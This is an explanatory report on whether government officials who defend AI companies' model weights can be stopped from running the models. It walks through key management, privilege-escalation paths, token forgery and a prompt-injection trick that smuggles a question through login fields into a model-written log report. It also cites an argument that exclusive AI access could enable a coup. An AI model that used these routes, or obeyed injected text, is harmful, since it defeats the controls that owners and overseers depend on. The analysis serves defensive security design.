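# Can the People Who Defend AI Model Weights Be Prevented from Running the Models?

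## Why governments may help defend AI companies, and how a model is stored and run

An AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is stored as a very large file of numbers called model weights. Training produces the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable software and hardware. Running a model on an input to get an output is called inference. A few American companies keep the weights of their most capable models secret. Foreign intelligence services have an obvious interest in copying them, and the United States government has offered to help the companies prevent this.

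People who watch a network for intruders, inspect servers for tampering or look after encryption keys often need privileged access, meaning administrative rights that ordinary users do not have. Some of those rights could also let them run the model. The question is whether technical measures can let a defender (a person or agency with access to a company's systems to protect them) do this work without being able to run the model. The answer may be different for one dishonest official than for an agency whose staff all act under the same orders.

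### What the weights are

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic, multiplying them by tables of weights. It uses the results to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. The finished model's abilities depend on the final values of the weights.

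A report by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explains why weights are an attractive target. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids those costs and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of its layers. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and a thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. These prices are old, but there is little reason to think that the gap between the cost of training and the cost of use has closed. A stolen copy also runs without the company's usage rules and monitoring.

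The weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, take up terabytes. Copying them out of a data centre therefore takes a while and leaves traces, which helps the owner protect them. The architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can memorise it.

RAND's study covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights, not the misuse of legitimate interfaces. This leaves a large gap for this report's question, because a defender who can send prompts to a running model can use it without stealing it.

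### From storage to an answer

After training a model, a company can encrypt the weights before storing them, so that someone who steals a disk cannot read them without the key. The company manages that key with a key management system (KMS), a service that holds encryption keys and controls which requests may use them. The KMS usually relies on a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. Often, one key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which never leaves the HSM, encrypts the first.

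To run the model, software on a server requests the key to the weights from the KMS. The KMS checks which machine or account sent the request and whether its policy allows it. If it does, the KMS has the HSM decrypt the key and returns it to the server. The server then decrypts the weights and copies them into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. A frontier model rarely fits on one accelerator. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, so it would need at least five accelerators with 200 gigabytes of memory each, and more in practice because they also need room for intermediate results.

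A user's question then arrives over the network. The serving software checks the account, splits the text into tokens and sends them to the accelerators, which compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The accelerators need the weights in readable form to compute these probabilities. Encrypting the stored weights therefore protects them from someone who steals the disk, but offers little protection from someone who controls the machine while the model runs.

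That exchange depends on several layers of equipment and software. The lowest layer is the building, with its locks, guards, power and cabling. It houses the hardware, which includes servers, accelerators and network equipment. Firmware, the low-level software stored on each device, starts the device and controls it before anything else loads. Many machines then run a hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual ones and keeps them separate. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, which manages files, memory and running programs, and the serving software runs on top of that. The security of each layer generally depends on the layers below it. For example, an ordinary hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it hosts, regardless of the restrictions set in that machine's operating system.

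The KMS and the control plane operate alongside this stack. The control plane is the set of administrative interfaces through which staff create, change and shut down machines, accounts and policies. An engineer with enough rights in the control plane can remotely start a new server or change who may log in to an existing one.

### Why the companies may need help

The public evidence of espionage concerns people and conversations more than weights. In October 2026 prosecutors alleged that an OpenAI software engineer had hidden a recording device in an office where the company held confidential meetings, some about its dealings with governments, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, reported that researchers saw the case as a reason to limit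 employees' access more tightly. Anthropic told investors, in a filing before its stock-market listing in November, that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more to try. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes the filing and relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and Anthropic from the wider intelligence community. RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of a then-leading model leaked permanently.

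RAND's report also introduced the scale that people in the field now use to discuss how well a company protects its weights. Each security level (SL) corresponds to the attackers the defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber organisations |
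| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

The scale is based on expert judgement. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, six of them government information-security staff, and asked which attack routes on a long list each class of attacker could use. The published scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. The later SL5 Standard sets out controls meant to reach the scale's top level.

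A company can buy guards, encryption and good engineers more easily than it can buy knowledge of what a foreign intelligence service can do. RAND had no public evidence for a small number of the advanced state techniques it listed, but included them because several experts testified that states had used them. A company will struggle to defend against a technique it has never heard of, and most of the people who have heard of these techniques work, or used to work, for governments. Governments also hold records that help in vetting staff.

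It is less clear how far voluntary help can go. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a second RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four approaches after looking at how American regulators and industry bodies secure nuclear plants, chemical works and other high-risk sites. They thought that binding standards under a new law were the most likely to produce defences that could resist a nation-state. They ranked voluntary cooperation, which the United States has so far chosen, last on security because it helps only the firms that take part, and only in particular areas. Under this approach, the government shares intelligence and opens its vetting and penetration-testing programmes to companies.

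### One agency as defender and user

President Trump made the offer on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 4(c) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include:

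- sharing threat intelligence
- joint red-team exercises, in which a friendly team plays the attacker
- help with vetting personnel
- security research that companies cannot undertake alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive.

Some of this help requires no access to a company's systems. For example, an agency can email the company a list of hostile network addresses. Strengthening the security of a working data centre may require access, and section 4(c) does not specify how close officials would come to the machines.

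The memorandum also makes these agencies customers. Under section 2(a), they must give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". Section 4(a) gave the defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to speed up the purchase of new models from several suppliers, the same period as for the security partnerships. Another clause is meant to stop any supplier from switching off a system the armed forces depend on.

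Three days earlier the president had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the NSA a further role. The NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, insider risk and use, but does not specify them. Its drafters had evidently considered that officials might misuse a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a different concern, that sensitive details about models also become a target in federal systems once they collect there.

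Within the NSA, this work falls to a centre the agency set up in 2023 (Associated Press, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia*, 2023). It has since been renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center, after the administration's preferred term for AI. On its *Super Intelligence Security Center* page, the NSA gives the centre the goal of defending the nation's AI together with industry and, at the top of the page, the task of promoting the adoption of AI in national security systems.

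"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not say whether he meant using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government facility, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. Defense One, citing the New York Times, noted that the agency was already experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos model, both to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. In September, the NSA's cybersecurity chief, whose side of the agency handles defence, said that AI would make analysts' work "much faster", as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

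None of this is evidence that the NSA would use a security partnership to run a model without permission. An agency that can get a model by contract has less reason to do that. But contracts come with conditions and can lapse. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 for a time during an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax limits on some military uses. The agency would be most tempted to run a model without permission during a dispute like these, when it wanted a model that its maker would not supply.

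### What has followed the deadline

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. The NSA's (2026) announcements from late August to 8 October include no partnership with an AI company under section 4(c). The closest is an 8 September warning about Chinese firms distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. On 20 October the NSA (2026) and other agencies issued guidance on handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intent. In early December the agency told operators of national security systems to strengthen their encryption after discoveries by AI companies, and several of those companies publicly backed the push, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. This cooperation doesn't require officials to log in to a company's machines.

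NIST's notice *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre signed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These involve the companies' models more directly. They cover testing before release, so they give officials some use of a model but no role in guarding it.

No arrangement made public by early December 2026 appears to place government defenders inside an AI company's systems. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the memorandum provides for a classified annex, and *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the government's dealings with AI companies remain confidential. Who directs an agency's staff can also change without a public decision. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated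 Press, 2026) cites two former government officials who said in November that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A company that agrees to let in one agency may not know who will direct that agency's staff a year later.

### Who thinks what

Cloud providers and chip makers sell hardware that they claim can keep a machine's own administrators from reading the data and programs on it. If they are right, a company could let government staff maintain its servers while preventing them from obtaining or using the weights.

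Many security researchers doubt that the claim holds against a determined state. They have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware, in some cases with cheap equipment and physical access to the machine. A defender who can move freely around a data centre may have that access as part of the job.

A third group worries less about the hardware than about who ends up with the models. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a handful of people seize power, because someone who can use AI systems for the work no longer needs the cooperation of the many soldiers and officials who might refuse. They count exclusive access to the most capable systems among the main dangers, and say that heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies might abuse it. On that view, keeping government defenders away from the models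 removes one danger but leaves the companies' own access in place.

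## What it means to be able to run a model

A defender can run a model if they can take a series of actions, authorised or not, that ends with the model's answer to an input they chose. If no such series exists, the defender is excluded from the model.

Getting an answer takes five things:

- the encrypted weights
- the key that decrypts them
- enough computing power
- serving software
- a path for the input to go in and the answer to come out.

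The key is necessary because methods for computing on encrypted numbers were still far too immature for large models in 2025, when Pattern Labs (an AI security company) and Anthropic published *Confidential Inference Systems*.

### Five routes to an answer

A defender does not have to own all five items. An ordinary customer has only the path, and the company supplies the rest.

| Route | What the defender must hold | What the company supplies | Missing item that blocks it |
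|---|---|---|---|
| Querying through an approved interface | An account | Weights, key, computing power, software | The path, if the company closes the account |
| Using someone else's credentials | That person's password, login token or unlocked computer | Weights, key, computing power, software | The path, if the login also needs something the defender lacks |
| Starting another copy on the company's machines | The right to start a server that the KMS will trust, and a connection to it | Weights, key, computing power, software | The key, if the KMS refuses the new server |
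| Copying the weights and running them elsewhere | Weights, key, computing power, software and a path | Nothing after the copying | The key, or the weights if they cannot leave the building |
| Getting an authorised person or service to submit the query | Influence over the input, and sight of the answer | Weights, key, computing power, software and an authorised path | Either half of the path between the defender and the helper |

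Many officials already have approved access to AI models. In April 2026 OpenAI opened versions of its models with fewer guardrails to vetted agencies at every level of American government, as Gold reported in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (2026). Developers often give the Commerce Department's testing centre models with reduced guardrails, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The NSA wants access to every model, as Defense One reported, so it could end up guarding a model that it can also use through an account. It could then run the model until the company closed the account. A fair test of exclusion would therefore be whether the agency could still run the model after that.

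There is also a reported case of people running a model with someone else's credentials. In April 2026, members of a private online forum started using Anthropic's Mythos on the day the company announced a limited release. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that they guessed where to find the model from leaked details of Anthropic's past practices. Both outlets relied on a Bloomberg story with one unnamed source, who provided screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had reached its own systems. If it had not, the group ran the model without access to the weights. A defender who resets passwords or inspects employees' laptops could run a model the same way, with less guesswork.

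Companies routinely start new copies of a model to handle more traffic. Someone who can start and connect to a server that the KMS trusts has a private copy of the model without needing to see the weights or the key.

Copying the weights takes more equipment, but it puts the model beyond the company's control. A thief who copies the weights from a machine's memory after decryption doesn't need the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could also keep an encrypted copy until they obtain the key or someone breaks the encryption.

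The last route may not need privileged access. A defender could ask an engineer to try a "test" question and send back the result, or put the question in a file that an automated service will pass to the model.

### Reading the weights and using the model

A person can use a model without being able to read its weights. An official with an account, for example, can question the model all day even if the company has sealed the weights so that its own engineers cannot read them.

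An official who looks after storage may be able to copy every file that holds the encrypted weights and still be unable to run the model, because without the key the files are terabytes of apparently random data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think a company can protect stored encrypted weights less strongly than the machines that decrypt them.

Someone who can switch a model off may have neither power.

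Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that, with a KMS, decryption depends on being authorised under the KMS's policy rather than on knowing the key. Administrators can change that policy, so a storage official who cannot decrypt the weights today may be able to after a single change of settings.

### How much hardware it takes

A person with the decrypted weights still needs a machine with enough memory to run the model, but a single server can be enough. A server with eight 192 GB accelerators has 1,536 GB of accelerator memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB, which leaves 536 GB free.

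AMD, a chip maker, sells a board with eight accelerators of exactly this size, made to fit standard servers.

The leftover memory holds intermediate results for every token, so longer conversations and more simultaneous users need more of it. Kimi K2 is a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. SGLang's *Kimi K2*, a guide from a maker of serving software, calls for eight accelerators with at least 140 GB of memory each and suggests limiting conversation length to save memory. With an older type of accelerator, long conversations need at least sixteen, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*.

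Kimi K3, the much larger successor, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its files take up about 1.56 TB, and AMD (2026) ran the model on eight of its newer accelerators. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes the model as barely fitting in one of Nvidia's latest eight-accelerator servers and as needing at least sixteen accelerators from the previous generation.

A smaller machine is enough if the user accepts a compressed copy, which may give somewhat worse answers. The cloud company DigitalOcean rents out a server with eight 192 GB accelerators, with an 861 GB version of Kimi K3 and the serving software already installed. DigitalOcean's *Kimi K3 2-bit on 8x MI300X* (2026) explains that a less compressed version of 1,509 GB would load but leave almost no working memory. The customer needs no decryption key because Moonshot AI has published the weights. A few minutes after the server starts, the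 customer can log in and find the model's web address and an access key.

Companies rarely disclose the size of their secret models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters in 2025. One or two servers would be enough for a small team of analysts, though far too slow for millions of customers. A shortage of computing power is therefore unlikely to stop a government agency that has the weights. Inside a company's data centre, one extra copy of a model could be easy to miss.

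### Not permitted, not able alone, not able as an institution

People can mean three different things when they say that a defender cannot run a model.

People who say that a defender cannot run a model may mean that the defender is not permitted to. Suppose a contract forbids officials to log in to the servers that run a model, but the password they use for maintenance also works on those servers. The contract may deter the officials from running the model, but they are still able to do so.

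People who say a defender cannot run a model may mean that the defender cannot run it alone. If the company changes the login to require two officials at once, one dishonest official cannot run the model without a partner. This is exclusion of an individual, and it protects against bribery, blackmail and curiosity.

They may instead mean that the agency as a whole cannot run the model. The two-person rule does not prevent this if both officials work for the same agency, because its director can order them to log in together. An agency is excluded only if it cannot run the model even when all its defenders cooperate. This requires some necessary step to be impossible for everyone, or to depend on a person outside the agency who can refuse.

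An agency may sincerely offer the second kind of protection to a company worried about the third. Vetting officials more thoroughly reduces the risk from an individual official but does little about the risk from the institution, because a well-vetted official also follows orders.

### Rights a person could come to hold

The people who can decrypt a company's weights include anyone who could use their existing rights to obtain permission to do so. A list of the accounts that already have permission would leave these people out.

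Consider an official whose maintenance role includes starting servers and choosing what software they run, but not decrypting anything:

```
maintenance role
      |
      |  step 1: starts a server that runs under
      v
serving role
      |
      |  step 2: asks the KMS to use
      v
decryption key for the weights
```

The maintenance role has no direct access to the key, so the official is not on the list of people who can decrypt the weights. But the official can gain that ability in two steps, by starting a server that runs under the serving role and then using software on that server to request the key.

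Amazon's cloud has a well-known version of this problem. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) describes how a user who is allowed both to assign a role to a machine and to start machines can launch one with more access than they have themselves. A user who is allowed to edit the KMS's policy can also gain access, by adding themselves to it.

A single check can also miss access rights that a program holds only some of the time. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) studies the accounts that programs use in a large organisation's Microsoft cloud, and reports patterns of growing privilege that appear only when the accounts are tracked over time. A program that gains a decryption right only during a weekly update could look harmless if checked on any other day.

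Exclusion therefore has to cover every right a defender can reach. A company can find these rights by drawing all its roles as a graph like the one above and following the arrows.

### Why no test works for every system

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no program can work out, for every access-control system, which rights can be obtained.

They described a system as a table. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column for an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Subjects are also objects, so one subject can have rights over another. Commands change the table. Each one checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a fixed series of steps that can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object.

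A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands, however long, can make the right leak.

The proof builds an access-control system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine moves along an endless tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. In the access-control system, each subject stands for one square of the tape and owns the subject for the next square. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol on its square. One further right marks the machine's position and current state. Each command carries out one move of the machine, and when the machine reaches an unused part of the tape, the command creates a new subject.

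The system leaks a particular right only if the Turing machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it ever will, so none can tell, for every access-control system, whether a right will leak. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) points out that a search through the possible commands will find a leak if there is one, but may go on forever if there is none.

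A company may still be able to check its own system, because the result only rules out a single method that works for every system. Harrison and colleagues stressed that people could still settle individual or restricted cases. They gave an algorithm for systems in which every command makes only one change, though they considered such systems too simple to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected the original proof of how hard that case is. Also in 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a different system whose safety can be checked in time proportional to its size, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*.

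The creation of new subjects causes much of the difficulty. Banning the deletion of rights alone leaves the problem undecidable, as Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes. Banning the creation of subjects and objects makes it decidable, because the number of possible tables is then finite, but Harrison and colleagues showed that an exact answer could still take an impractically long time.

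A company can get a cautious answer much faster by ignoring deletions. Commands in this model check only that rights are present, so an extra right never stops a command from working. The checker keeps adding every right that some command could add, and stops when nothing new appears. With 300 subjects, 1,000 objects and 10 kinds of right, it can add at most 3 million rights. If the defender still has no decryption right at the end, no sequence of those commands can provide one. If the defender does have one, the result may be a false alarm, because the real system might have deleted a right needed to get it.

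The answer holds only for the roles and commands in the table. Cloud systems create new accounts and machines constantly, so the company must either restrict what defenders can create or repeat the check after each change. The table also doesn't cover software flaws or defenders who physically tamper with the hardware.

The checker must also decide whom to trust. Harrison and colleagues advised first removing "reliable" subjects from the table, those who could pass on a right but will not. To test exclusion of an individual, a company can remove the defender's colleagues. To test exclusion of an institution, it must keep all the agency's officials in the table and remove only outsiders it trusts not to pass on a right.

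A defender without permission to run a model might still run it through a trusted person who is fooled, or through a program that is doing what it was built to do. Harrison and colleagues gave the example of an "indirect" right, which lets one subject read a file through another subject that has permission. The command for this gives the first subject the right to read the file, then immediately deletes that right. The table of permissions looks the same afterwards, but they still counted this as a leak. A defender who gets a company's service to submit a question to the model is in much the same position, and an auditor who compares the permission lists before and after will find no difference.

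### Hard cases

An official who monitors a service may be able to read what customers ask and what the model replies, for instance if the service decrypts messages before passing them to the model. This is a serious breach of privacy, and the official may learn a great deal, but they are not running the model, because other people chose the questions. If they can also slip a sentence into a document that a customer will upload, however, they may be able to ask a question of their own and read the reply.

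An official who can alter a model's instructions and read its answers can run the model. Companies usually put standing instructions ahead of the user's question, for example to set the model's tone or forbid certain topics. The serving software combines the instructions and the question into one sequence of tokens, as vLLM describes for Kimi K3, so whoever writes the instructions writes part of every input.

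It is harder to say whether officials are running a model if they never see its answers. Many models can operate other software by including commands in their output. An official could instruct such a model to search some code for weaknesses and attack the ones it finds. This should count as running the model, because the official benefits from the commands it outputs. An official who can only make the model refuse certain questions is not running it, although this gives the official considerable power over the people who are.

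A company might have a model read its logs each night and write a security report for the officials who guard its network. The officials would receive the model's answers to a question the company chose. This arrangement prevents them from running the model only if they cannot steer the report, which is hard to guarantee because they create log entries all day. One of them could type a question into the username box of a login page and look for the answer in the next morning's report.

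The company can reduce this risk by restricting the report to fixed fields, such as the machine, the time and a severity score. Some serving software, including vLLM, can force a model's output into a set format, which leaves little room for a hidden answer. The company could also have a weaker model write the reports, so that an official who managed to steer it would not be using the guarded model. If the guarded model writes the reports in free text and officials can send it follow-up questions, they have an approved interface to it.

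## What defensive work requires, and what powers it brings

A defender can observe a system, advise the people who run it, or act on it. An official who reads a company's firewall logs is observing. An official who tells the company to block an address is advising, because a company engineer decides whether to do it and makes the change. An official who logs in to the firewall and blocks the address is acting.

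If an agency sends a company a program and the company installs it without examining it, the agency is in effect acting on the company's machines, not just advising. Permission to read logs can also give a defender more power than it seems to, because logs sometimes contain login tokens, short strings that a service accepts in place of a password. Anyone who copies a valid token can act as its owner until it expires.

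Stopping power is the ability to isolate a system, shut it down or revoke access, without the ability to start or use it. For example, an official has stopping power over a server if they can disconnect it from the network but cannot reconnect it or log in to it.

### The work, task by task

The table compares the least access each task needs with the access defenders commonly get in corporate networks. Frontier AI companies may already grant less. The last column lists the ways a defender with the common access could run the model: through an approved interface, with someone else's credentials, from another copy on the company's machines, by copying the weights, or through a helper (an authorised person or service that submits the question).

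| Task | Least access that suffices | Access usually granted | Routes it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | None: the agency sends reports and the company searches its own systems | A shared channel, sometimes with copies of logs | None, unless the logs contain tokens or passwords |
| Watching network traffic | A one-way copy of connection records (who connected to what, when, how much) | Devices in the path of the traffic, some of which decrypt it | Credentials; helper, if the device can alter messages |
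| Security software on servers | Alerts, and a switch that isolates the machine | Software with the deepest system rights, which its operator can update and command remotely | Credentials, another copy, copying the weights, helper |
| Patching | Supplying a patch that company staff test and install | Administrator rights on the servers or the update system | Credentials, another copy, copying the weights, helper |
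| Hardware and firmware inspection | Examining machines that hold no weights or keys, before installation or after removal | Visits to running machines, sometimes with the right to install firmware | Another copy, copying the weights |
| Identity management | Reading the list of accounts and rights; disabling accounts | Creating accounts, resetting passwords, assigning roles | All five |
| Key management | Reading the policy and the record of key use; disabling keys | Editing the policy on who may use a key | Another copy; copying the weights, if the defender can also reach the files |
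| Red-teaming | Attacking a replica that holds random numbers instead of weights | Attacking the live network within agreed limits | Any of the five, if the attack succeeds |
| Incident response | Reading preserved logs; isolating machines | Temporary administrator rights on many systems | All five |

An agency may also have an approved interface to a model for reasons unrelated to its defensive work. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the NSA had such an interface to Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April 2026.

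Defenders could do most tasks with only the powers to observe, advise and stop. Companies grant them broader powers because the work then goes faster and needs fewer of the company's own staff. An outside specialist with administrator rights can install a patch in minutes, but one who can only advise must wait for a company engineer to read, test and install it.

Red-teaming is harder to limit, because the team's job is to find access that nobody meant to give. CISA (2024), the American agency for civilian cyber defence, reported that in one exercise its red team broke into a federal organisation and went undetected throughout the first phase. The team also used the organisation's trusted links with outside partners to break into another organisation. A red team that did as well at an AI company could probably run the model at some point, even if its contract forbade it.

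A replica without real weights avoids this problem but never matches the live network exactly. For example, a mistake in one engineer's account settings may exist only in the live network. The company could also let the team attack the live network and try to reach a harmless marker file placed next to the weights. Reaching the file would show that an attacker could get to where the weights are stored, but a team that can read the file can probably read the weights too.

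### What the NSA does for defence contractors

The White House memorandum offers AI companies technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners", meaning the firms that supply the armed forces. The NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* page describes four free services for these firms. Three work from outside the firm's network, and the firm runs the fourth itself.

*Protective DNS* is a filter that blocks computers from looking up sites known to be malicious. To reach a website, a computer normally looks up its numerical address in a directory called the Domain Name System (DNS). The filter combines commercial lists with the NSA's own knowledge, according to DC3 (2024), the Defense Department's cyber crime centre. Security Magazine reported that the service examined more than 4 billion queries during a six-month pilot. Whoever runs the filter can learn which sites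 a firm's computers look up, but not what the computers send to those sites.

The NSA's *Cybersecurity Services* (2024), a leaflet for contractors, reports that the filter has made 4 billion blocks. More than 140 million of these, or roughly one in thirty, came from indicators the NSA had supplied, and commercial lists presumably account for most of the rest. The NSA's share may still include the attacks that matter most, since commercial suppliers are less likely to know about them.

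*Attack surface management* looks for weaknesses in the machines a firm exposes to the internet. The service lists those machines, scans them and ranks the weaknesses by whether attackers are already exploiting them, as the NSA explains. The firm makes the repairs.

*Threat intelligence collaboration* is a secure channel through which NSA analysts send the firm's analysts unpublished reports and answer their questions.

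*Continuous autonomous penetration testing* uses an automated tool to attack the firm's internal systems, either as an outsider or as a malicious insider with or without a password, and list what it could reach. The tool comes from Horizon3.ai, whose page *Fortifying the Defense Industrial Base (DIB)* explains that the company handles enrolment and contractors then launch the tests themselves. The NSA started the programme for small contractors in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*. SC Media's *Free NSA cyber services program expands* reports that the first year's 20,000 hours of testing found 50,000 weaknesses, 70% of which were fixed.

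An NSA official announced those totals, so at least summary results reach the agency. An AI company should ask who can see the detailed results. A list of the ways an insider could take over its servers would help the company fix the weaknesses, but anyone who wanted to run the model could use it too.

None of the four services requires a firm to give an NSA employee an administrator's account. Firms sign a framework agreement, and the NSA signs non-disclosure agreements. One contractor configured its firewall for the services within fifteen minutes. Taking part doesn't oblige a firm to report incidents to the NSA, although its defence contracts may. Any firm that has a current contract with the department qualifies, so some AI companies probably qualify already.

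The NSA's services show that a spy agency can provide useful defence without entering a client's systems, but they are weaker evidence about frontier AI companies. The NSA says the services protect against "some of the most common" ways that states break in, and it designed the penetration tests for small businesses with no experience of testing. Frontier AI companies mainly need help against uncommon methods, which may require closer access.

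### Lower layers and login systems

An administrator's power depends heavily on which layer of the system their rights cover. A program can use only the parts of memory that the operating system allows it to, so an administrator who controls the operating system can read the serving software's memory, and the serving software cannot prevent this. Controlling the hypervisor or firmware usually gives an administrator the same power.

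*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to accelerators. Firmware implements all of an accelerator's other protections, so an attacker who can change the firmware can switch them off. The standard therefore proposes that accelerators accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if the person installing it has full control of the server.

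The rule that lower layers control higher ones has exceptions. A guard who controls the building's power can switch off all the servers but cannot read anything stored on them. The hardware that chip makers sell to keep administrators out would be another exception, if it works as claimed.

The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage showed how much power the operator of security software can have. CrowdStrike's software runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, so that it can see what other programs do. On 19 July the company sent out a faulty data file that crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start properly, and staff had to repair them by hand. Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of the program, but that setting did not apply to data files. An agency that ran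 such software on an AI company's servers could change what the servers do without logging in to any of them.

In the SolarWinds intrusion, revealed in December 2020, attackers hid a back door in an update to Orion, the company's program for monitoring and managing networks. The United States government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Around 18,000 customers installed the update, and the attackers went further into a much smaller number of networks, including those of nine federal agencies. In some of them they stole the key that signs login tokens, which let them log in to cloud services as any user they chose. A foreign state could exploit a defender's tools at an AI company in the same way, so giving an agency more access also gives the company more to protect.

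When an engineer logs in, the login system signs a token with a secret key. Other services check the signature and accept the token without asking for the password again. Anyone who has the key can sign a token in the engineer's name. An administrator without the key can often impersonate the engineer too, though more slowly, by resetting the engineer's password or registering a new phone for the second login step. In both cases, the services' logs will show the engineer's name.

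In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a single stolen key to forge login tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its email service made the tokens work for business and government accounts too. The hackers read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the American commerce secretary. An administrator of an AI company's login system may likewise be able to use the model as any employee, even if their own account has no access to it.

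### What the SL5 Standard asks for

Thiergart and colleagues belong to a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. They drew on advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, among others. The preliminary draft of the standard, version 0.1, covers only measures that companies must begin years ahead, such as buildings and chips. The team is building mock data centres with frontier AI companies, according to MATS, a research training programme.

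The standard assumes an attack with the resources of about 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It proposes a network with no outside connections. This network contains *weight enclaves*, smaller networks that hold the weights and every machine that needs to read them. Each enclave sits in a single building. Only software that the company has tested and signed may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively.

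Hardware also limits how much data can leave an enclave each second. The weights are very large and the answers are short, so a low limit can let answers out while making it impractically slow to copy the weights. The authors give no figure and list the right limit as an open question. The table below uses made-up limits for illustration. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 million bits per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

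| Outbound limit (illustrative) | Time to copy 1 TB of weights | Pages of text that can leave per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 42,000 |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 4,200 |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 420 |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 42 |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 4 |

The last column assumes 3,000 bytes for a page of plain text. Even the lowest limit in the table lets out several pages every second, more than a team of analysts could read. A cap that blocks copying of the weights therefore still allows people to use the model. An official who can send questions to a model inside the enclave can also read its answers at a terminal in the same building, where the cap does not apply. The design is meant to permit this kind of use, since it lets software outside the enclave query the models inside it.

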